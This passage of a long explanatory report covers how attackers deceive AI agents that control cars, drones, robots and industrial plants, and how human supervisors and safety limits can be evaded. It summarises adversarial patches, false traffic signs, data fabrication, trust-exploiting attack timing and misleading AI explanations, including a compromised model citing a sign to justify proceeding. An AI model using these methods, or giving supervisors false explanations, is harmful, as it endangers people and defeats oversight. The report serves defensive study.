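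Eslami and Yu therefore propose monitoring the stability margin (1 minus the spectral radius) and the peak amplification, both calculated from each new gain. A persistent decline in the stability margin would suggest slow drift. The controller can calculate the peak amplification before it applies the gain. In their example, a peak amplification limit of 10 would have allowed the normal gains and rejected the harmful replacement. They describe these ideas as preliminary and do not measure false alarms. The monitor also needs an accurate model of the vehicle, and a heavy pallet changes how the vehicle responds.

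Limits on the gains themselves are simpler. In the drift simulation, each update changed the gains by only about 0.2% of their normal overall size, so a limit on single changes would probably not have stopped the drift. By the time the system became unstable, the total change was about 27%. A 10% limit on the total change would have stopped the drift after 51 updates. It would also have blocked the sudden replacement, which differed from the normal gains by almost their full size. However, this limit would also prevent the agent from making large adjustments when they are needed.

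*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an industrial system that already applies this kind of limit to setpoints, or targets. A language-model agent adjusts the setpoints of a plant that supplies very dry air to industrial rooms. Each change goes through one piece of code, which checks the permitted range, the size of the step, the total change per hour and overall, and the time since the last change. The code then writes the value, reads it back and records the command.

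Targets need their own limits because monitoring the gains doesn't check them. A target is added to the command separately and doesn't appear in A − BK, so a corrupted agent could order a dangerous speed while the stability margin and peak amplification stayed normal. But a false value may have little effect even if the controller accepts it. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can turn access to industrial controllers into lasting physical effects, notes that a valid write may be irrelevant to the process, or the controller's own program may overwrite it before it has much effect.

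## What protection does a human supervisor give, and how can the supervisor be deceived?

Limits on gains or speeds would still let the warehouse vehicle take pallet 14 to bay 7, because every speed and turn on the way is allowed. A person who knows that the pallet belongs in bay 3 could notice the mistake. Whether they do depends on their role, what they can see and how much time they have.

People around the vehicle can have at least five roles, and one employee may have several of them in a single shift.

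| Role | Time to act | What the person can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving orders | Minutes, before the trip | A wrong task, if the vehicle repeats the order back | Most errors have not happened yet |
| Approving actions | As long as the vehicle can safely wait | A plan that doesn't match the order | The request may contain false information |
| Monitoring | Seconds to minutes | An odd route or an unexplained stop | The screen may be wrong, and attention drifts |
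| Taking over | Often a few seconds | A dangerous movement | The person must first understand what is happening |
| Bystander | Perhaps a second or two | A vehicle coming towards them | They don't know the task and may have no way to stop the vehicle |

Bystanders have the least time and authority, but they see the vehicle directly. People in the other roles often depend on pictures and data from the system's own cameras and computers, which an attacker may control.

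### Deceiving the agent and getting past the operator

An attack on a supervised agent has to deceive the agent and also get past the person:

success rate = share of attempts that fool the agent × (1 − share of the resulting errors that the person catches)

Suppose an attack fools the agent 90% of the time and the operator catches 60% of the errors. The attack then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of attempts. If months of reliable service make the operator less watchful and the catch rate falls to 20%, the same attack on the same agent succeeds in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of attempts, twice as often as before.

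These figures are only an illustration, and the 60% catch rate for ordinary faults may be far too high if the attacker's false data also reaches the operator's screen. If this happened in half of the cases and the operator caught none of those, the attack's success rate would be 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 63%.

Research on adversarial examples rarely measures the operator's part. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, filtered a public list of 9,275 papers on the subject from 2021 to 2025 by keywords and text similarity, then checked the candidates by hand. Only nine papers, about 0.1%, engaged meaningfully with human factors. The automatic filter may have missed some papers, and the list leaves out most research on pilots and drivers, who have been studied in their own fields. Still, most published success rates for adversarial examples cover only the first half of the formula.

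### Trust and the timing of attacks

A person's catch rate can also change during an attack, because an obvious error makes them more careful. Fan and colleagues modelled this with a reliance level r. If r is at or above a threshold, the person accepts the AI's decision, and otherwise they make their own. After each task, r changes according to

new r = α × old r + (1 − α) × score for the latest task

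Here α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of past experience. Suppose α is 0.5, r starts at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.7. The person gives an attacked task a score of 0.3 and any other task 0.9. An attack on the first task lowers r to 0.55, so the person makes the second decision alone. If nobody attacks the second task, r rises to 0.725 and the person trusts the AI again.

Suppose also that the AI is always wrong when attacked and wrong 20% of the time otherwise, and that a person deciding alone is wrong 10% of the time. The expected results over ten tasks are as follows.

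| Tasks attacked | Attacks that succeed | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 |
| First and second | 1 | 2.5 |
| First and last | 2 | 3.5 |
| All ten | 1 | 1.9 |

Attacking every task leads to slightly fewer errors than not attacking at all, because the person makes all the decisions after the first failure and, in this example, is more accurate than the AI.

In Fan and colleagues' simulation of ten tasks, two attacks did more damage than any larger number, and they worked best at the beginning and the end. But two is not always the most damaging number. With the numbers in the example above, a single good result restores trust, so an attacker who struck every second task would succeed five times.

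The simulation shows what could happen under its assumptions. Fan and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 80% and the person's at 90%, and assumed that the attack could not mislead the person's own judgement. They also assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the person's trust would change. In their mathematical argument, they assumed that trust depends mainly on the latest result, but in the simulation they gave past experience 80% of the weight.

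*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a later experiment with more than 200 people that only partly supports this model of trust. Participants received AI advice with either honest or misleading explanations. Their trust in each task depended mainly on that task's explanation and carried over little from earlier tasks. Trust did fall gradually when participants repeatedly detected deception, and a run of correct advice restored it. Real people may therefore become suspicious more slowly than the simulated person did, which would let an attacker strike more often.

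### When the operator's screen is wrong

The best-known case of deceived operators is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that attacked the Siemens controllers of uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. It did not involve an AI agent. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) recount in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* that it changed the speed of the centrifuges in ways that damaged them over time. Meanwhile, it replayed data from normal operation, so the operators' screens showed a stable process.

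No operator, however attentive or well trained, could have found the sabotage from those readings, and more staff would not have helped if they had all relied on the same screens. To catch such an attack, operators need information from a source the attacker has not compromised, such as a vibration sensor with its own display or a colleague standing next to the machines.

According to Malikussaid and Sutiyo, operators watched during the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid as the attackers moved the cursors on their screens and opened circuit breakers at several substations. The operators were locked out of their own systems and could not stop the attack. More than 230,000 customers lost power. The attackers also flooded telephone systems, which made it harder to respond.

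A supervisor therefore needs a way to see the process and a way to stop it, neither of which depends on the computer under attack. The warehouse vehicle's operator might have a separate ceiling camera and a stop button with its own connection to the brakes.

### Cloned voices and false explanations

An attacker can also deceive the supervisor directly. For example, someone might phone the warehouse operator with a cloned version of the manager's voice and ask for approval of a delivery to bay 7. Forged video could then show the operator a clear route. Hatami and colleagues warn about such deepfakes (realistic synthetic media) but do not measure how often operators fall for them.

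Software that looks for traces of forgery may not keep up with new image generators. Hatami and colleagues note that detectors trained on fakes from older generators do worse on fakes from newer ones. They see more promise in checking where a message or recording came from. A camera can attach a cryptographic record of an image's origin and later edits, and a supervisor can ask a caller to respond to an unpredictable challenge. The warehouse operator could also hang up and ring the manager on a known number. None of these checks would help if the real manager had been deceived, and a signed image can still show a staged scene.

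A compromised agent can produce false evidence too. In the CHAI experiments, GPT-4o detected an obstacle but cited a sign as a reason to think it was safe to proceed. A supervisor who read only this explanation might have approved the action.

*When AI Persuades* tested how much such explanations affect people. The attacker could change only how the explanation presented the AI's wrong answer, not the answer itself, the question or the available choices. Participants reported trusting wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as correct answers with honest ones. The most effective explanations cited authoritative evidence such as statistics, kept a neutral tone and used reasoning that suited the subject. People were more vulnerable on harder tasks, and they were more vulnerable in medicine and business than in mathematics and law.

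The participants judged advice and didn't control machinery, so the experiment doesn't show how often a plant operator would approve a dangerous action. In their earlier paper, Fan and colleagues had suggested that users defend themselves by asking the AI for an explanation and checking whether it is plausible. The experiment casts doubt on this defence, because an attacker can make a false explanation plausible. If the vehicle's planner reports that bay 3 is closed for cleaning, the operator should check this against a source that the planner cannot change, such as the cleaning schedule or a phone call to someone at the bay.

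### False alarms

An attacker can also make a safety system so annoying that people turn it off. *A View from the Cockpit* reports a study in which 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a simulator during attacks on three systems. One warns of other aircraft and tells the pilot how to avoid them, another warns of nearby ground, and the third guides the aircraft to the runway.

False collision warnings made pilots climb and descend unnecessarily. On average, they followed more than four of these instructions before reducing the system's sensitivity. By the end, 26 of the 30 pilots had restricted the system, including 11 who had switched it off. Across the study, pilots switched off the attacked safety system in 38% of cases.

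Most of the pilots had realised that the other aircraft were not real. Turning the system down reduced their workload, but also their protection against a real collision. In the warehouse, a compromised agent could report imaginary obstacles until the operator disabled the obstacle alarm, so the attacker could remove this safeguard without breaking into it.

### Noticing a problem without recognising an attack

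Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it, can explain why an operator does nothing during an attack. People may also notice a problem but fail to recognise it as an attack because they blame a more familiar cause.

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested how 30 student pilots responded to false navigation data, which appeared on the main display without triggering an alarm. On one flight, the false data led towards the wrong airport. A moving map still showed the aircraft's true position, so a pilot could have discovered the error by comparing the two displays.

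The pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond across the three test flights. An aircraft at the planned speed of the flight to the wrong airport would travel about 2.5 kilometres in that time. Beginners averaged 52.3 seconds and the most experienced group 42.0 seconds. More experienced pilots also handled the situations better overall.

All the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, which could lead them to follow the wrong procedure. Many pilots, at every level of experience, then looked for evidence that supported this explanation. This last finding is tentative because a single observer classified the behaviour using categories that had not been validated. The experiment also left out air traffic control and backup alarms, either of which might have helped the pilots.

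Drivers can make a similar mistake. Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 car owners online for *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023). Participants could tell that a stop sign and a road surface looked abnormal, but on average still leaned towards thinking an AI would recognise the sign and the lane lines. They were especially overconfident about the road, where an adversarial patch looked like dirt. Each then watched a video of one of the attacks making a simulated car fail, and most did not think an attack was the cause.

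The participants rated AI below human drivers, so they did not trust the technology blindly. Garcia, Chen and colleagues likewise found that people thought an AI was worse than they were at classifying road signs. Someone can believe that AI is worse than a human driver and still overestimate how well it copes with an attack.

Some attacks give a human supervisor very little to notice. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes stripes of sunlight on a road that a car's software mistakes for lane markings. In a study with recorded driving scenes, viewers raised an alert in about 20% of clear-day trials with the stripes and 14% of those without them, so some of the apparent detections may have been chance. A driver who doesn't recognise the stripes can still prevent a crash by reacting when the car starts to leave its lane, but has less time to do so.

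### How quickly can a person take over?

*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) defines takeover time as the interval between a signal to take over, such as an alarm or an event on the road, and the driver's first intervention. Braking, steering and pressing a button all count as interventions. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of such research, found that mean takeover times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

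An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. A quick response may still be the wrong one, as when a driver grabs the wheel within a second but swerves into another lane. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of a takeover also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation.

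A deceived agent may give no warning, because its software has not detected a problem. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which an automated car fails to detect a motorcyclist while overtaking and will hit them unless the driver intervenes. The car gives no warning, so the driver's response time includes the time needed to notice the error, which studies of takeover requests leave out.

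Suppose the warehouse vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second towards a person 8 metres away, whom its detector has missed. It needs 2 metres to brake, as calculated earlier, so braking must begin within 6 metres, or 3 seconds. If the operator took as long as the average driver to respond after noticing the danger, they would have to notice it within about 0.3 seconds. Any delay in the video link would leave less time.

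### Does human approval help?

Supporters of human approval argue that a person can catch errors a machine misses. People often know things that are not in the agent's input, and they can judge its behaviour without understanding the attack. Fan and colleagues give the example of a driver who has not seen an altered stop sign but notices the car speeding up when it should be slowing down.

A laboratory experiment supports this view. In it, 36 people supervised three or six simulated drones at a time while also counting road junctions in camera images. They received warnings that someone might be spoofing a drone's satellite navigation, but almost half of these warnings were false. To check a warning, they compared the view from the drone's camera with its reported position on a map. They correctly identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. So when they decided that a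 drone was under attack, they were right about 85% of the time, compared with 53% for the warnings alone.

However, the conditions favoured the participants, who received a specific warning, had time to investigate and could use a camera that the attacker had not reached. Even so, they missed 22% of the real attacks. The experiment did not test whether they would have noticed an attack without a warning.

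The argument against human approval is that people tend to start approving requests routinely. The research that Fan and colleagues reviewed suggests that people under tight deadlines tend to follow an AI's advice, even when the stakes are high. They may also accept suggestions without much thought when a task seems unimportant. If a fleet of warehouse vehicles requests approval 400 times in an eight-hour shift, the operator has an average of 72 seconds for each request, even with no other work. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the operator will see one about every 25 shifts, after thousands of safe requests.

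Human approval is most useful for decisions that are rare, can wait and can be checked against independent information, such as a change of destination for a valuable pallet. For urgent or very frequent decisions, such as braking, requiring approval may make the operator responsible for errors that they have little chance of catching. Those decisions need physical limits or an automatic fallback instead.

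A system can reduce the number of requests by asking a person only when the AI is uncertain. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used this rule in a simulated surveillance team of ground vehicles, an AI agent and a human analyst. However, an attack can make an AI confidently wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits did, and under this rule the person would never receive the cases where they were needed most.

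Wan and colleagues also considered that an attacker might have manipulated the analyst. Their system occasionally gives the analyst an image with a known answer, and a replacement takes over if the analyst's reliability falls too low. They tested this only in simulation, but a warehouse could use a similar method to measure how often its operators catch false requests. The fleet software could sometimes send a request with a deliberate mistake, such as the wrong bay, and block the trip if the operator approved it. The result would probably overestimate how many real attacks the operator would catch, because an attacker would try to make the request more convincing.

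## When does a deceived agent cause physical harm?

An error that the operator doesn't stop can hurt someone only if it also affects what the machine physically does. A car's detector may miss a pedestrian in one camera frame and find them again in the next, with no change to the car's path. Whether an error causes harm depends largely on how long it lasts. At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), a car travels 1.5 metres during a 0.1-second error and 15 metres during a one-second error.

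Suppose an obstacle is 25 metres ahead and the car brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, so that it needs 15 metres to stop. After an error of 0.1 seconds, it still stops with 8.5 metres to spare. After an error of one second, it has only 10 metres left and hits the obstacle at

√(15² − 2 × 7.5 × 10) ≈ 8.7 metres per second

Late braking still helps, because the car then has only a third of its original kinetic energy.

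### From a wrong output to an accident

Driving software usually acts on objects tracked over several frames, not on single frames. A program called a tracker links detections across frames into one object with a position and a speed, and it keeps tracking the object for a while if a few detections are missing. To hide an object, an attacker therefore has to suppress nearly every detection until it is too late to brake.

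In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether altered stop signs that fool a detector also make a car run them. They printed altered signs from earlier research, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and used the measured detection rates to simulate a car with a tracker, planner and controller. The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against the detector it targeted. But none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 miles an hour.

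The 71.2% figure is misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest ones the detector couldn't find an ordinary stop sign either. The detector's average miss rate for the unaltered sign over the same nine ranges was about 66%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

The attacks also failed just before the car had to start braking. At 30 miles an hour, it needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 20 and 15 metres from the sign, a different detector still recognised the sign altered to fool it in 90.4% of frames. The car covers those 5 metres in about 0.37 seconds, or roughly four frames at ten frames a second. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all four would be 0.096⁴, less than one in 10,000. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and the rest of its software, the share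 of runs with a violation rose by around 70 percentage points.

A tracker can also make a small error worse. In recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and its movement history, and started tracking the motorcycle as a new object. This object's history was too short for the software to predict where it was going.

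A similar failure occurred without an attacker in March 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. But its software kept reclassifying her, and each time it did, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

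At the next stage, planning, a false obstacle directly ahead or a wrong position has an obvious effect, according to Zhang and colleagues, whereas a misread sign or a wrong prediction causes a collision only in particular traffic situations. Complete driving systems also have features that research prototypes often lack. Baidu's Apollo software, for example, smooths an object's recorded path before predicting its movement and may skip the prediction if the object is hardly moving. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out might therefore work on a prototype but fail on Apollo.

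A controller or a simple rule applied after planning can overrule a deceived model. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed adversarial patches in front of three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. They had white-box access to the vision models but could not change anything else in the programs. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three.

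Patches designed to steer the car off course were less successful. In two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, the patches changed the direction the model chose, but the car stayed on course. Both programs have a rule that ignores the model's direction if it points too far from the next point on the GPS route. The cars stayed in lane even when the researchers replaced the model's output with a constant left turn. With the rule switched off, the patch made TCP leave its lane, but NEAT still turned correctly, probably because of its controller. Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

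Designers can't easily add a similar rule against unnecessary stops, because a rule that overrides braking could make the car hit a real person. This is one reason an attacker can stop a car more easily than steer it.

An emergency braking system is the last chance to avoid a collision, provided the attacker has not deceived its sensor too. The Uber car was a Volvo with such a system, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. An attacker can also cause harm by triggering emergency braking. *Seeing is Deceiving* describes a vehicle that braked for a false obstacle created with mirrors. With the mirrors at 30 degrees, the obstacle appeared only when the vehicle was a few metres away, so the vehicle stopped abruptly. On a busy road, the vehicle behind might not have stopped in time.

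A wrong decision after a collision can make the injuries worse. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the event as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 6 metres. No attacker was involved, but the case shows that a fallback such as pulling over is safe only if the software has correctly identified what happened.

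### Why the easiest deception may be the wrong one

An attacker who needs several errors in a row has to decide which one to cause first. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe this as a sequence of choices. They model the whole system as a set of states, which for a car might be lane keeping, decelerating, passing, parking and stopped. In each state s, the attacker picks an action a† that they want the car to take, and succeeds with probability α. If they fail, the car does what it would have done anyway. The chance that the car moves to state s′ is then

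α × [1 if a† leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × P(s′ | s)

where P(s′ | s) is the chance of that move in normal driving. For example, if α is 0.4 and the car would make the move by itself 10% of the time, the total chance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

The attacker wants a policy, a list of the best action to aim for in each state. Choi and colleagues calculate it by modeling the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The attacker earns a reward when the car reaches the target state, and the reward shrinks the longer this takes.

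Suppose an attacker wants to deceive a car into stopping in a moving lane of traffic. The attacker could first make it decelerate, which works with probability 0.8. Once it is decelerating, a second deception makes it stop with probability 0.1. Alternatively, the attacker could first make it start parking, which works with probability 0.4. Once it is parking, the second deception makes it stop with probability 0.9. To keep the example simple, the attacker gets one try at each step and the car never makes these moves by itself.

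| What the defender does | Deceleration route | Parking route | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cuts the easiest deception from 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cuts the last step of the parking route from 0.9 to 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.08 |

An attack that starts with the easier deception succeeds overall 8% of the time, compared with 36% for one that starts with the harder deception. A defender who tests each component separately would probably address the easier deception first, because it works with probability 0.8, but this would not stop an attacker who starts with the harder one. The defender should look for the steps that the most successful complete attacks depend on.

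The best attack also depends on how the car normally behaves. If it tends to drive around obstacles, a false obstacle in its lane only makes it overtake. The attacker would then have to fake a blockage across several lanes.

Choi and colleagues describe the paper, dated November 2026, as work in progress, and the framework has not been tested in the field. It assumes that the attacker knows all the states and how likely each deception is to succeed, which few real attackers would. It also assumes that a failed deception has no effect, though in practice it might make the car do something that neither the attacker nor the designer intended. The researchers have not yet studied defences in detail, but they suggest that designers might make a system safer by changing its states and the moves between them, as well as by strengthening each model.

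### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign recognition in a commercial car. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee showed that such an error could also change a car's speed. In their test, a 2016 Tesla misread a slightly altered 35-mile-an-hour sign as 85, and its cruise control began to speed the car up.

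The group behind the stop-sign simulations, led by Ningfei Wang, then tried published attacks on several commercial cars and presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but overall success rates were much lower than expected from results on research models. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory, so it stays in effect even if the camera then loses it.

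This memory makes a sign harder to hide, because the attack has to succeed in every frame in which the car could detect the sign. If the attack succeeds in each of n frames independently with probability p, it hides the sign in all of them with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 20, this is only 12%.

The same memory makes it easier to plant a false sign, because one detection may be enough. If the system detects a false sign in just 10% of frames, the chance of at least one detection in 20 frames is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real frames aren't independent, and a system may require several detections before it accepts a sign, but memory would still help an attacker plant a sign more than hide one.

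*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a later test of false signs on two production systems. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that cars recognize as traffic signs but most people don't. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the pictures for real signs. The researchers drove each car past a false speed-limit or "children crossing" sign ten times per set-up, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

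A symbol on the display is a weaker result than a change in speed, and the researchers did not measure speed changes in the production cars. In a simulator, where they did, a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Three older attacks never made it stop because the software recognised their signs too late to affect the car's decision. In outdoor tests, the DiffSign picture fooled a detector from up to 30 metres away, compared with about 15 metres for one of the older attacks.

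### Driving models without a separate planner

Some newer driving systems use a network that turns camera images directly into a planned path, which leaves fewer stages at which another program could correct an error. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners, each of which scores a fixed list of possible paths and follows the highest-scoring one. With white-box access, they changed each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Under attack, the planners chose paths that led to a collision in 25.8% to 50.7% of scenes.

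Two of the planners had components that estimated collision risk, but these relied on the same altered image as the rest of the planner. None of the planners had an independent check on the final path. The benchmark scores single planned paths in recorded scenes, so the planners could not use later frames to correct themselves. The collision rates therefore measure how often one altered image can produce a dangerous plan, and a real car might recover from some of those plans.

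In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo models over whole simulated drives, letting errors build up. These models take camera images and text and produce a written explanation and a path. At each step, the researchers randomly changed capital letters, scrambled words or misspelt parts of the input text, without adding new instructions. In up to 72% of drives, the car's distance from its correct position exceeded that in a normal run by more than a set threshold. This figure counts deviations rather than crashes, although collisions also became more common. A simple filter on the text greatly reduced the effect.

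The written explanations were a poor guide to what the car was doing. Some changed while the path stayed nearly the same, and others barely changed when the path changed a lot.

A deceived car can cause harm without crashing. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker who drives in front of a car and displays a series of patches that steer it to a place the attacker chooses. Both vehicles obey traffic lights and stop signs, so other drivers would have little reason to notice. The researchers demonstrated the attack in a simulator and on a small model car, so it is unclear how well it would work on a full-sized car with other sensors.

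### Drones that come too close

Some of the strongest evidence of physical effects on products already on sale comes from attacks on drones. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) studied drones that follow a person and judge the distance by the person's size in the camera image. The person being followed opens an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern, and the tracking software locks onto a small part of it. Because the target now looks smaller, the drone flies closer.

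If the tracked part is a fraction s of the target's original size, a drone that starts at distance d settles at about s × d from the target. With s = 1/4 and a start of 12 metres, it stops 3 metres away. To bring the drone within reach, the tracked part has to keep shrinking as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues tested this with a drone they had built, which a person carried forward by hand to imitate flight. The drone always came within half a metre when the pattern kept the tracked part shrinking, and never did otherwise.

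They then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software. A HoverAir X1 came within half a metre in 80% of flights and a DJI Neo in 60%, close enough for the person to knock them down with the umbrella. With only ten flights each, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Both normally follow from only about 2 metres away. A DJI Mini 4 Pro started at 12 metres and never came within half a metre, but in 60% of flights it came within 9 metres, the assumed range of a net gun. The attack works on some products, although only one of the researchers' umbrella patterns fooled the commercial drones.

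### How the consequences differ between sectors

The same kind of error can have very different results in different machines.

| System | Time from error to harm | What people can reverse | How the harm could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Often a few seconds or less | An unnecessary stop, but not a serious injury | Through shared software or data, or a vehicle behind that can't stop |
| Robots | Less than a second if a person is within reach | A misplaced object, but not always a broken one | Through a shared model, planner or wireless link |
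| Drones | Less than a second if the drone loses stability, longer if it drifts off course | A wrong route, if the drone still has power to return | Through a radio signal that reaches many drones at once |
| Power grids | Milliseconds to hours | Many power cuts within hours, but damaged equipment may take months to replace | From one part of the grid to the next |
| Medical devices, such as insulin pumps | Minutes to hours for a wrong dose | Some effects, if someone notices in time | Through shared software or a cloud service |

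Drones have very little time to correct errors in their motion sensors. PX4, a widely used flight controller, runs its fastest control loop 400 times a second, according to Zhang and colleagues. False motion readings can therefore affect the motors within milliseconds, whereas a false position reading may take several seconds to move the drone somewhere dangerous.

Harm from an insulin pump develops slowly. If a false glucose reading leads to an overdose, nobody can remove the insulin, but the patient can take sugar to counteract it. However, the patient may be asleep and not notice in time. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain Medtronic insulin pumps and change their settings. It knew of no patients harmed by such an attack. The weakness was in the wireless link, so exploiting it didn't require AI.

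Damage can spread through a power grid without further deception. When one line switches off, its power flows through other lines, which may overload and switch off too. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the grid companies restored power within about six hours, partly by sending staff to operate the equipment by hand. Recovery would have taken far longer if the attackers had destroyed large transformers.

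Vehicles in a fleet that run the same software can all make the same mistake. After the 2023 accident in San Francisco, Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars because any of them might have pulled over in the same way. An attack that uses a printed sign affects only the vehicles that pass it.

An attacker can deceive a vehicle through sensor data shared by other vehicles, even if it never encounters the attacker's sign or signal itself. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated an attacker who changed another vehicle's position in the data that cars exchanged. When the false position was in the victim's lane, the victim braked on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost about half its speed within a second. When the false position instead put a stopped vehicle outside the lane, the victim failed to brake. In the worst case, it was still travelling at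 22 kilometres an hour with 0.1 seconds, or about 60 centimetres, left before the collision.

### The public record up to December 2026

Confirming that a malicious attack on an AI agent had physical effects would require evidence that someone acted deliberately, that they influenced the agent's own decisions, and that the machine moved or stopped as a result. Well-known cases usually lack at least one of these.

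| Case | Was it deliberate? | Did it work through an AI agent's decisions? | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Yes | No | Damaged centrifuges |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | Yes | No | Power cuts |
| Uber test car, 2018 | No | Yes | One death |
| Traffic cones on driverless cars, 2023 | Yes, as a protest | Yes | Cars stopped in the street |
| Cruise driverless car, 2023 | No | Yes | A serious injury |
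| Ecovacs robot vacuums, 2024 | Yes | No, intruders controlled them remotely | Unwanted movement |
| Umbrella tests on commercial drones, 2025 | Yes, by researchers | Yes | Drones captured or knocked down |

The traffic cone protests come closest to meeting all the conditions. In July 2023 activists in San Francisco placed cones on the bonnets of driverless cars to oppose their expansion. The cars' software kept them stationary until someone removed the cones. The activists deliberately disrupted an AI agent in public, but they used no hidden pattern or forged signal, and they aimed to block the cars rather than injure anyone.

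In an ordinary intrusion in May 2024, attackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, shouted insults through their speakers and used one to chase a dog.

Most attacks on industrial controllers are also ordinary intrusions. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states disclosed intrusions in August 2026, allegedly involving Iranian attackers. US agencies warned the same month that unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers, but that campaign did not target AI systems.

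Some military cases are harder to classify. Armed forces deliberately send drones off course with false satellite signals, but many of those drones only follow a stored route and are agents in a very weak sense. Much of the remaining evidence comes from demonstrations, some of which measured a model's decisions rather than a vehicle's movements, as in CHAI's test with printed signs and small robotic cars.

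The table contains no confirmed case of someone injuring a person by deceiving an AI agent. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because they would be difficult to prove. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) shows what a complete proof might look like. In one simulated crash, a stationary vehicle broadcast a false speed. In response, the software of the vehicle behind requested a speed of 18 metres per second. That vehicle accelerated from 0.57 metres per second and hit the sender two seconds later at 6.57 metres per second. The researchers could establish the cause because the simulator had recorded the message, the command and the movement. After a real crash, such records may be incomplete, and the attacker might already have removed a deceptive sign or switched off the transmitter.

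## What can keep the physical system safe when the agent is compromised?

Adversarial training, input filters, backdoor detectors and human approval all let some attacks through. Designers therefore also need measures that limit the damage once an attacker has corrupted the agent. These can work without identifying the attack. For example, a brake can stop the warehouse vehicle before it reaches a person, whether the dangerous command came from a printed patch, a poisoned memory or a stolen password.

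### A simple monitor between the agent and the motors

Run-time assurance means checking a system's actions while it operates and overriding the unsafe ones. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001. It treats the main controller as untrusted and adds two simpler programs, a monitor and a fallback controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version in which a learned controller runs the machine only while the monitor detects that the safety conditions hold.

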